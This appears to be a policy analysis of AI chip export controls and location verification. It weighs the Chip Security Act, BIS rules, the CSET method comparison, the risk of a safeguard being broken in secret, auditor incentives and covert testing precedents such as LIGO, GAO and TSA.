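Supporters tried to pass the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the attempt in July, along with China's objections. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the supporters needed.

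House Republicans then released the text of the defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 8 December. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported the next day that the bill would require the Commerce Department to refuse every licence to export the most advanced chips to companies in China, Russia, Iran and other countries of concern. It would also limit shipments of certain chips to China and Macau to half the volume that American customers receive.

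Negotiators may have changed the March provisions when adding them to the defence bill, which binds no one until Congress passes it and the president signs it. If the March deadlines survived and the bill became law in December 2026, exported chips would need a basic mechanism by December 2027. Commerce could take until December 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms and until December 2030 to require them. Between December 2027 and December 2030, exports could therefore depend on techniques that were already available in 2026.

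### The export rule of 19 November 2026

BIS already has new powers over who uses chips abroad, under an interim rule that it published on 19 November 2026 and that took effect the same day. Morrison Foerster explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

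The rule measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The rule's threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

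The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries exempts companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports the sale.

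Location reports cannot show whether a Chinese company is renting 700 of a data centre's H100s or 7,000, so a seller that collected nothing else might not know that its customer had exceeded the threshold. To enforce the rule, BIS would need ownership records and some measure of how much computing each customer had used.

NVIDIA's requirement that foreign neoclouds join Fleet Intelligence is the clearest current example of a sale term that depends on a safeguard. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA has not given a start date, listed the chips covered, or said what will happen to companies that decline. BIS's licence requirements apply whether or not a customer joins.

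By contrast, the United States allowed sales of NVIDIA's H200 to China case by case, so a location check would have found no violation once a licensed buyer had the chips there. Tang and Tran (2026) concluded in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the policy eased Chinese companies' shortage of computing power without slowing China's effort to make its own chips. NVIDIA has since stopped selling licensed H200s in China, according to Faisal.

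### CSET's comparison of location checks

In October 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a study of how well different methods could enforce these controls. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote the study with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They compared five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation included satellite positioning, methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to, and ping-based location verification.

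A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and ping-based verification met all four criteria. All the others failed on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

An owner could deceive the methods that failed. Mailing a chip to an inspector proves that the owner has it, but not where the owner normally keeps it. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that an owner could stage a video inspection, or perhaps use AI to generate the footage. Inventory software depends partly on what the owner enters. By contrast, an inspector who visits in person can handle the chip and choose which machines to open, and an owner cannot make a timed reply travel faster than light.

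The two methods that met CSET's security criterion could still be broken, so the criterion is better understood as a minimum that the other methods did not meet.

CSET recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets all four criteria. The Chip Security Act could be more permissive. Faisal describes it as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", and CSET found inventory monitoring methods insecure. If Commerce accepted them, every exporter could comply with the law while BIS received reports that a dishonest owner could falsify fairly easily.

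The researchers compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would probably detect. In every scenario, ping-based verification detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspection.

This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on one convenient set of assumptions. But the 10 million scenarios came from one modelling exercise rather than from observations of smugglers, so a mistake in the exercise's structure could affect them all.

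The ranking is also little help in discovering a secret break. Suppose $1 million spent on pings finds 200 diverted chips, while the same money spent on inspections finds 50. If BIS puts $900,000 into pings and $100,000 into inspections, it finds 180 + 5 = 185 chips while the pings work, compared with 200 from pings alone. After a secret break, pings alone find none, and BIS takes this as a sign that chips aren't being diverted. With the mixed budget, inspections still find five chips, and each is evidence that the pings are wrong.

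Feldgoise also recommends physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up leads. But follow-up visits would go mainly to chips that had failed a check, and a secretly broken safeguard would not flag the chips inspectors need to find. BIS would find the five chips in the example only if it also inspected data centres with clean reports.

Feldgoise acknowledges that ping-based verification has "serious limitations". Voltgrid News, relaying another outlet's account of CSET's work, reports that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, so it cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. At the speed of light, an uncertainty of 0.2 milliseconds in the round trip causes an error of that size. The method also cannot identify a chip's user, and a well-resourced opponent might fake a location. Feldgoise expects the checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers'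 costs, but thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter.

### The argument from near-blindness

Supporters of location checks answer these criticisms by pointing to how little the United States now knows about where exported chips are. Dorsey (2026) wrote in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a piece for the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, that "we have no idea where they go". BIS relies on trade data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and occasional visits abroad. These methods have led to prosecutions, but Feldgoise believes they are not enough.

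Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers got more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is over four times as many as NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence covers. Together, the smuggled chips would provide as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

The true number of smuggled chips could be much lower or higher. Court cases and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum. Researchers at CNAS and the research group Epoch AI have built statistical models to estimate the rest. Feldgoise compares the problem to an iceberg whose hidden part could be 50% or 90% of the whole. If investigators had found 50,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 100,000 if 50% were hidden and 500,000 if 90% were.

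Public records also show only part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), an American organisation that studies illicit networks, searched six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned. It concluded that its findings almost certainly understated the real volume. It also found that the ultimate owners of Megaspeed, the Singapore company named in the new Supermicro indictment, may have ties to China. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth of NVIDIA hardware from 2022 to 2025.

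With so little information, even a weak check could help. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that an early sign of suspicious activity would let BIS act faster and choose its targets better. IAPS likewise considers a mechanism worthwhile even if it can be evaded, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. A smuggler who now needs only a shell company and some new labels would also need someone who could defeat the chip's security.

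This is a strong argument for checking chips that the United States would export anyway, but a much weaker one for exporting more. If BIS would otherwise refuse to let a chip go to a certain data centre, then without the location check the chip would stay in the United States, and BIS would know it was there.

Critics doubt that BIS can learn what it most needs to know from a chip's location. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The November rule exists largely because of this problem. The article also calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale, a claim that is harder to defend now that Fleet Intelligence covers so many GPUs.

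Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further, predicting that users will circumvent any single point of control, and recommends several layers of governance. CSIS asks whether controls inside chips can substitute for enforcement by officials. Critics object that the Chip Security Act does not specify what happens if someone compromises the security itself. The March text would require companies to report evidence of tampering, but BIS would still have to decide whether to stop new exports, which older reports to disregard, and what to do about chips already abroad.

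### What a failure after export would cost

The last of these problems could be the largest, because the United States cannot recall chips it has shipped. As an illustration, suppose the United States exports 1 million chips a year because a location safeguard lets it check where they are. At the end of year 2, smugglers secretly find a way to defeat the safeguard on every chip, and BIS discovers this at the end of year 5.

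In those three years, BIS approves exports of 3 million chips because of a safeguard that no longer works. The break also lets owners of the 2 million chips already abroad move them without raising an alarm. By the time BIS learns of the break, 5 million chips have no working safeguard. Many would still be with honest owners, but BIS could not use the safeguard's reports to tell which ones.

The length of the deception determines how much computing a cheat can do. If the United States exports N chips a year, the break comes after b years and it stays hidden for h more, the unchecked computing time is

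N × (bh + h²/2)

The term bh covers chips already abroad when the break happens, and h²/2 covers chips that arrive later, which go unchecked for half the hidden period on average. With b = 2 and h = 3, the total is 1 million × (6 + 4.5), or 10.5 million chip-years. If BIS discovered the break after one year instead of three, the total would be 2.5 million, less than a quarter as much.

BIS could halt new exports as soon as it discovered the break, but the chips already abroad would be much harder to deal with. Buying back 5 million chips would cost $125 billion at $25,000 each, the price implied by rebuilding.tech's figures. Smugglers would also have little reason to sell. If the chips were in 500 data centres and inspectors could visit ten a week, checking each site once would take almost a year, which would give owners who wanted to hide something plenty of warning.

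The damage would lessen as faster chips appeared and the older ones lost value. A firmware update might repair the safeguard, but only on machines whose owners installed it. Offline licensing would come closest to a recall, provided that the smugglers had not broken it too.

### Adding a safeguard to a limit or replacing the limit

The harm from a safeguard failure depends heavily on whether the government keeps its old export limits when it adopts the safeguard. Suppose the old limit allows 200,000 chips a year, and the government would allow 1 million a year if it relied on the safeguard instead. The table, again an illustration, shows the situation after five years.

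| Policy | Chips abroad | Chips with no working check if the safeguard works | Chips with no working check after a secret break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old limit, no safeguard | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Old limit and safeguard | 1 million | 0 | 1 million |
| Safeguard replaces the limit | 5 million | 0 | 5 million |

Replacing the old export limit with the safeguard can leave more chips unchecked than the limit alone, whereas adding the safeguard to the limit cannot. If q is the chance that the safeguard is secretly broken, replacing the limit leaves q × 5 million chips unchecked on average, which exceeds the 1 million under the old limit whenever q is above 20%. This threshold is the old export volume divided by the new one, so a tenfold increase in exports would lower it to 10%. Counting the income from the extra sales would raise the threshold.

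The Chip Security Act mostly belongs in the second row, because it would add a check to exports the law already permits. The ban and the volume cap in the December defence bill would limit the damage in China even if every location report were false. RAND's exemption and Burga's proposal to send more chips to partly trusted countries belong in the third row.

A policy can also move from the second row to the third without a new law. BIS must now decide on licences for Malaysia and four other countries, whose buyers may offer Fleet Intelligence records to support their applications. If officials used the records only to reject suspicious buyers, the safeguard would add to the existing limits. But if the records led officials to approve sales they would otherwise have refused, each approval would replace a little of those limits with reliance on the safeguard, and nobody would have decided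 how many chips to export on that basis.

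## Security theater and the incentives to overstate reliability

When a buyer offers location records to support an export licence application, BIS has to judge how far to trust them. Much of what officials hear about a safeguard's reliability comes from people who benefit if it is trusted, such as the company selling it or the politician who promised it would work, so it can get a better reputation than it deserves even if none of them lies.

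### Feeling safe and being safe

Bruce Schneier uses the term "security theater" for measures that increase people's sense of safety more than their actual safety. He used it in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*, according to TechTarget's *What is security theater?*. One of his examples, quoted in Mother Jones' *Security Theater* (2009), is the photo ID check in an office building. Nobody has explained how proving that a visitor owns a photo ID protects the building, but a uniformed guard checking cards looks like security.

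Schneier (2007), in *In Praise of Security Theater*, describes a hospital that fitted newborns with electronic ankle bracelets that set off an alarm if a baby left the ward. About 233 babies had been abducted in the United States in 22 years, or one in 375,000 births, while one baby in 145 died in infancy. He concluded that the bracelets were mainly there to reassure mothers when staff took their babies away for tests. They also protected the hospital in court, where a jury might sympathise with a grieving mother more than with abduction statistics.

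The hospital acted in good faith, and Schneier thinks it made a reasonable choice. The bracelets eased the mothers' fear, which had been greater than the risk justified. Theater can also deter some attackers. In *Beyond Fear*, Schneier wrote that it "scares off stupid attackers" and people who do not want to take the risk.

A weak chip safeguard might deter a small smuggler who did not know how weak it was. It might also reassure a treaty partner who overestimated how much its rival was cheating, which matters if suspicion alone can start a race. But if the rival has secretly broken the safeguard, the partner is already too confident, and more reassurance makes its judgement worse. A partner who later learned that the safeguard had been for show would probably also distrust the next one.

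### Who gains from a good reputation

A company that sells a safeguard wants customers to think it works. A chip company may care more about the exports that a trusted safeguard would allow. Its engineers can sincerely believe in the product because they have fixed every flaw they know about. NVIDIA's chief executive was fairly cautious before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that Fleet Intelligence would "help detect and prevent chip smuggling", but that no company could stop smuggling alone.

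An agency has to show that its programme works, and BIS has few staff. Transformer describes the agency's resources as "extremely constrained". A location safeguard would give BIS an impressive figure to report, such as 99.9% of chips passing their monthly check, but the figure would be the same or better if someone had secretly broken the safeguard.

Officials may also have little reason to check whether a safeguard has been broken. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody has broken it. A thorough test would find the break, and announcing it would do 10 units of damage to the official's reputation, so the expected damage from testing is 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the official orders no test and the break becomes public anyway, the scandal does 30 units of damage. If a break has a chance p of becoming public before the official leaves office, the expected damage from not testing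 is 0.2 × 30 × p = 6p, which is less than 2 when p is below 1/3.

The official therefore does better not to test whenever p is below one third. If a break has a 10% chance of coming to light each year and the official stays for three years, p is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. This is below the threshold, so the official does better to leave the safeguard untested and pass the risk to a successor, although the country would benefit from knowing whether it had been broken.

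Congress can change this calculation by making officials more likely to have to answer for what they missed. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). At Huang's hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why the government had let NVIDIA put profits ahead of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But fear of a hearing could also make an agency more reluctant to write down its doubts.

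A government that has staked its reputation on a treaty has a lot to lose by announcing that the treaty's chip safeguard is broken. Opponents could say they had been right all along, and other members might leave. The government could avoid this without making a false statement by announcing that all declared chips had passed and letting listeners forget the word "declared", as politicians did with Syria's chemical weapons. Opponents have the opposite incentive and may treat every unexplained reading as proof of cheating.

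### Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit

Independent certifiers could correct these biases, but the company seeking a certificate usually pays for it. The best evidence on how this affects results comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran there with the state's environmental regulator.

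Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year. The rules looked strict. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But each plant chose its auditor, and the average price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

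The experiment covered 473 plants. In a randomly chosen half, it changed the system in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, averaging 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within ten days or so.
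4. In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated readings at some of these plants to check their auditors' accuracy. For particulates, air pollution that includes soot and dust, auditors had reported that only 7% of the plants were over the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

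The false readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the particulate limit, where the engineers found only 19%. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, probably because it was cheaper to make up a passing reading than to take a real one. A regulator could therefore learn little from the reports about which plants were clean.

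The regulator knew this and mostly reviewed the reports as a formality. Industry sued to have the audits abolished, arguing that nobody followed them up, and lost. The reports gave the regulator little false assurance because it did not believe them. The audits had become theater, though plants kept paying for them and officials kept filing the reports.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, which brought the rate down from about 29% to about 5%. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants where they had been randomly assigned, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining. The plants responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

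Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the bonus scheme started at the same time for every auditor in the new system. In response to the findings, Gujarat's regulator began changing its rules to make audits independent, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supports research on development programmes.

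Chip inspections could copy much of this design. Prosecutors allege that the Supermicro conspirators arranged for a "friendly" auditor, which would have been harder if someone outside the company had assigned auditors at random. A second team could also have made an unannounced visit to recount the servers.

Repeat visits are better at catching habitual cheating than a single false report, which might be all a smuggler with one large warehouse needs. A Gujarat audit team could cover up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had an independent 20% chance of a repeat visit, a team that falsified all 15 audits would have about a 3.5% chance (0.8¹⁵) of escaping detection, compared with 80% for a team that falsified only one.

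A chip's security certification is harder to check in this way. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the two numbers, but if a second laboratory finds a flaw in a chip that the first missed, the first may have been honest but less skilled or less lucky. The same may be true of the evaluators who missed the flaw in Infineon's chips. Assigning laboratories at random and paying them centrally would still stop a chip company from shopping for a lenient one.

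### Volkswagen and products built to pass

Honest testers can also get a false result if the manufacturer has designed its product to recognise the test. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars. Its software used signs such as steering wheel position to detect laboratory tests, and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. On the road it turned them down, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The first American models affected were from 2009, but the US Environmental Protection Agency did not make this public until September 2015. That month, Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

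Regulators' laboratory equipment had worked correctly throughout. The deception began to come out when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, paid West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the emissions limit and another 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. After the university published its results in 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It confessed more than a year later, when regulators would not approve its next diesel models.

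A dishonest chip maker could do something similar, because an attestation challenge also signals that a check is under way. It could also send evaluators a more secure version of the chip than it sold to customers. Crypto AG sold secure machines to some countries and weak ones to others, so testing a friendly government's machine would not have exposed the weakness in Iran's. A treaty partner should therefore want evaluators to choose chips from ordinary deliveries instead of accepting samples from the maker.

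There is no public evidence that any AI chip maker has done this. Volkswagen's case shows only that a large, well-known company can fool official tests for years when passing them is worth enough money.

### "Unextractable" keys

Claims about chip safeguards can be misleading even when nobody has rigged a test. In February 2026, the location-security company GeoComply and the American Security Fund, a nonprofit that promotes American leadership in technology, published a policy paper urging Congress to pass the Chip Security Act. GeoComply would benefit from the law. Exporters worried about smuggling can book a product demonstration on its web page *Location verification for export controls*.

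The paper calls the private key in an advanced chip "unextractable" and says that nobody can forge the chip's signature. These are design goals, and researchers doubt that today's chips achieve them. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against physical attacks by well-resourced opponents, possibly including states, as a problem that still needs work. Calling key extraction from a GPU "very difficult" might be accurate and would lead an export agency to ask how much it would cost a smuggler, a question that the word "unextractable" makes seem unnecessary.

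The paper also calls faking a shorter distance between a chip and a server "physically impossible". That is true only while no other device holds the chip's key, since a device in Kuala Lumpur with a copied key could answer for a GPU in Shenzhen. The paper acknowledges some technical problems, such as indirect cables and network congestion, but these cause false alarms rather than false passes.

People with nothing to sell can be just as confident. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, says BIS now has to choose between broad restrictions that push buyers towards Chinese chips and more exports that enable smuggling. It argues that location verification "resolves this dilemma" by letting American companies export more. But a secret break does the most damage when more chips are exported because people trust the safeguard.

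Researchers' own claims are often more careful. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, an early proposal for the flexible guarantees described above, expressed confidence that some version was technically feasible but called for more research on whether it could be good enough. This qualification can easily disappear as the idea moves from a technical report to a campaign and then to a speech in Congress. Even if each person honestly repeats what they understood, officials may hear only that the technology exists.

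Secure enclaves are protected areas of a processor used in confidential computing. AMD (2025) states in a security notice that physical attacks are out of scope for its enclave product. In October 2025, the technology news site Ars Technica reported that many companies using enclaves had made wrong, misleading or ambiguous claims about them. It also criticised chip makers for promoting enclaves for servers in remote places, where physical access is a leading threat, without making it prominent that physical attacks are excluded.

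Lennart Heim, who studies the role of computing power in AI policy, takes hardware-enabled mechanisms seriously and co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on them, but he has warned against advocating them prematurely and confidently. Advocates who promise too much could persuade a government to rely on an insecure safeguard, and its eventual failure could discredit better designs.

### "Potentially infeasible" tracking

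Chip companies also have a reason to make safeguards sound worse than they are. A legal requirement would cost money and could put off customers abroad, so companies that oppose one have no reason to advertise that they could easily comply. According to Mollman and Feldman, Huang told the Senate that not all customers or countries would necessarily accept Fleet Intelligence.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that when he raised technical safeguards with NVIDIA's representatives in private, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this".

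This is weaker evidence than a document would be. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), only Foster has described these conversations. He says NVIDIA never wrote any of it down, and the company did not answer the magazine's requests for confirmation. Foster also wants the bill to pass, and plans to propose a stricter one that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs.

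NVIDIA's actions support him, however. Three months before the association called tracking potentially infeasible, the company had announced software that could indicate which country a chip was in. In October 2026, MIT Technology Review asked whether the software could prevent smuggling. NVIDIA did not answer directly, replying that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion", a "drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had. By early December, NVIDIA was requiring foreign neoclouds to use the software. Huang was also telling senators by then that it helped prevent smuggling and that he believed smugglers were getting computers with NVIDIA's chips into China.

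NVIDIA's position changed along with its interests. In March, a location requirement was an unwelcome burden. By December, after weeks of scandal over Megaspeed, the company needed to show Congress that it was doing something about smuggling. It may also have learned more about the problem in between, as Huang said it had.

The association and NVIDIA's representatives could both have been sincere. The bill originally allowed only 180 days to put a mechanism in place, and a company might think location checks possible but not on that schedule or for every chip. It was also fair to call the checks "untested" against smugglers, even if Semiconductor Engineering could call the underlying methods "mature". Foster's account concerns only whether a location check can be built, which is different from whether it can be protected against an owner with a laboratory.

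BIS needs assessments from people who gain little whether the answer is "cannot be forged" or "potentially infeasible", since a midpoint between these claims would not be a good estimate. The CSET researchers are one example, as they favoured ping-based checks but also described their serious limitations. A safeguard does not have to be unbreakable to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that enforcement should have this aim, and that preventing all smuggling would be impossible.

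BIS can lose as much by believing overly pessimistic claims about a safeguard as by believing overly optimistic ones. In the earlier example, if the chance of a secret break is 5%, BIS's best policy is to adopt the safeguard and relax its other controls, for an expected loss of 5. If the industry persuades BIS that the safeguard is infeasible, BIS goes without it and expects to lose 40, or 35 more than necessary. If the chance of a break is actually 60%, the best policy is to adopt the safeguard and keep the other controls, for an expected loss of 28. If a vendor persuades BIS that the chance is only 5%, BIS relaxes those controls and expects to lose 60, or 32 more than necessary.

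## Planted violations and covert tests

BIS could stage a violation and see whether anyone notices, rather than choosing between a vendor's optimism and an industry association's pessimism. Suppose a location safeguard covers 1,000 data centres and raises no alarms for a year. That could mean that nobody moved any chips, or that 40 data centres sent chips to China and the safeguard could not detect it.

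Suppose BIS secretly arranges for 20 more chips to leave their declared sites. A safeguard that catches 95% of such moves would raise about 19 alarms, and one that can't detect them would raise none. A staged breach like this is called a planted violation, or plant.

### LIGO's sealed envelope

Physicists at LIGO, an American observatory with two detectors, had a similar problem in 2010. They were looking for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space-time from events such as colliding black holes. Nobody had ever detected one directly, so if they found nothing, they could not be sure their search worked.

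They therefore let a few colleagues secretly add false signals by moving the detectors' mirrors. Scientific American reports that a team of three could do this and that only those three knew whether they had. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) describes an earlier round, in which the number of false signals could be zero and the analysts would learn the number only after finishing their search.

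On 16 September 2010, LIGO's detectors recorded a strong signal that had been planted as a test. According to LIGO, the scientists on duty recognised the signal within minutes and alerted telescopes around the world. The analysts later calculated that noise alone would produce such a signal about once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. They didn't learn that the signal was false until 14 March 2011, when they opened a sealed envelope that disclosed the test.

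The secrecy made everyone more careful. According to slides from LIGO (2017), some scientists hoped for a Nobel Prize, while others assumed the signal had been planted and wanted to go to bed. Neither group could be sure, so both had a reason to keep checking.

The team had used outdated software and made a sign error when creating the plant, so the analysts misidentified one of the colliding objects and placed the collision in the wrong part of the sky. Somebody has to test the plant too, because a faulty one can make a good detector look bad.

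An earlier exercise went less well. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) explains that the false signal arrived while the ground was shaking at one detector, and a data-quality rule removed it from the main list of events. The analysts had planned to search such periods again, but the organisers revealed the details of the false signal before they did, so nobody knows whether the full procedure would have found it blind.

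LIGO also had to keep false signals out of its results. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) reports the search results with the signal planted in 2010 removed. *LIGO Virgo firedrills* adds that the detectors permanently record each planted signal in separate data channels, which analysts promise not to open. The ability to plant signals also raised the worry that someone could do so maliciously. After LIGO's first real detection, the team had to make sure this had not happened, according to *Simulating high-time resolution radio-telescope observations* (2022).

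### Bogus companies and radioactive material

Planting a violation takes more preparation, because the testers must not break the law themselves or put a dangerous product in the wrong hands. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly tested the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) this way. The NRC and the states license buyers of radioactive material that terrorists could scatter with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb".

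Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007), in *Nuclear Security*, describe how investigators invented two companies and applied for licences to buy radioactive material. One company got a genuine NRC licence in about four weeks without a visit. The investigators altered the licence to remove the limit on how much material they could buy, and two suppliers agreed to sell to them. They bought none, partly because they had nowhere safe to keep it. They withdrew the other company's application when a state examiner said she would visit its office, which did not exist.

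When GAO revealed the test, the NRC suspended its licensing programme until it could decide how to fix it. But the NRC disputed how much the result mattered, saying that the bomb GAO described would give off about as much radiation as a CAT scan (NRC, 2007).

GAO tried again with three companies and rented an empty office for each. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that the officials who visited two of the offices refused a licence, but a third official accepted the investigators' assurances and granted one. The site visits helped only when the visitor asked hard questions.

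In the next round, the investigators forged a licence instead of applying for one, and two American vendors sold them radioactive material. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) says investigators looked at each box on delivery and then refused it, so the material never left the control of the shipper or vendor. They also planned to test customs checks on imports, but gave up when they could not find a suitable foreign vendor that would use a shipper they had vetted. One foreign vendor checked the forged licence with a state regulator, which called the FBI, and the FBI then contacted GAO. NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* says GAO used five shell companies in all.

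The tests found the weakness, but the regulator has not fixed it. In March 2024, the NRC's commissioners split two to two on a rule that would have made vendors verify such licences. GAO still listed both of its 2022 recommendations as open in March 2026.

GAO's closest precedent for chip smuggling is an export test described in *Military And Dual-Use Technology* (Kutz, 2009). Investigators used a front company to buy export-controlled items, including a sensor suitable for guided bombs. Manufacturers supplied non-working copies, which the investigators mailed in plain boxes to a country smugglers were known to use. Officials there had agreed to receive the boxes, check that nobody had opened them, and send them back. American customs inspected none of the boxes. The American agencies were not surprised when GAO told them about the test, because they already knew they could not search every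 package.

### Airport screening

*Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, June 2015) reported that undercover testers got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Officials confirmed the figure to CNN, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA screeners failed to detect banned explosives, weapons at multiple airports*. If the tests were independent, three catches in 70 attempts imply a true catch rate very probably below about 12%.

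John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that his office had tested eight airports using auditors without special knowledge or training (Roth 2015, *TSA*). The first reports had instead described visits to dozens of airports by "red teams", or specialists who imitate attackers. Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* also says that the auditors lacked special skills. Their lack of training makes the result more worrying, because a trained attacker would probably have done at least as well.

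Roth's office sent its classified report to the department and to a House committee. Within 24 hours of hearing the preliminary results, the Secretary of Homeland Security summoned the leaders of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, and ordered a plan to correct the failures. Covert tests had produced bad results before. In *Frustrated Travelers*, Roth (2016) counts eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening since 2004. One found that checked-baggage screening had not improved between 2009 and 2014, despite more than $550 million in spending.

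In a later round, screeners, their equipment or their procedures failed more than half the time. When ABC News asked a source whether the failure rate was 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark" (Kerley and Cook, 2017, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*). We cannot tell whether screening had improved since 2015, because the details are classified and the later tests may have been easier.

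TSA also tests itself, and GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) shows how such tests can overstate how well screeners perform. In about 15,600 tests from 2017 and early 2018, checkpoint screeners caught more of the test items when local airport staff ran the test than when a headquarters team did. At one airport, the official in charge stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said staff often recognised a test because the organisers kept using the same bag.

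The tests also neglected some likely threats. TSA's own risk assessment listed 20 ways to attack through the faster lanes for trusted passengers, but only one of the 30 scenarios that its operations office tested in 2017 used those lanes. TSA's inspectors had also submitted nine vulnerabilities to a new process for fixing them, but by September 2018 the process had formally resolved none.

### Why people miss rare targets

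Some of the airport failures may have happened because people who rarely find what they are looking for give up each search sooner. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005, volunteers looked for tools among other objects on a screen. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

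This is called the prevalence effect. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that most of the extra misses disappeared in a similar task if volunteers could correct a hasty answer. But that same year, Wolfe's group found that the problem persisted in harder searches of simulated baggage. They also found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced it.

Airports use a related method called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and afterward notifies the screener that it was a test. Screeners see more threats than they otherwise would, and managers can measure how many the screeners catch.

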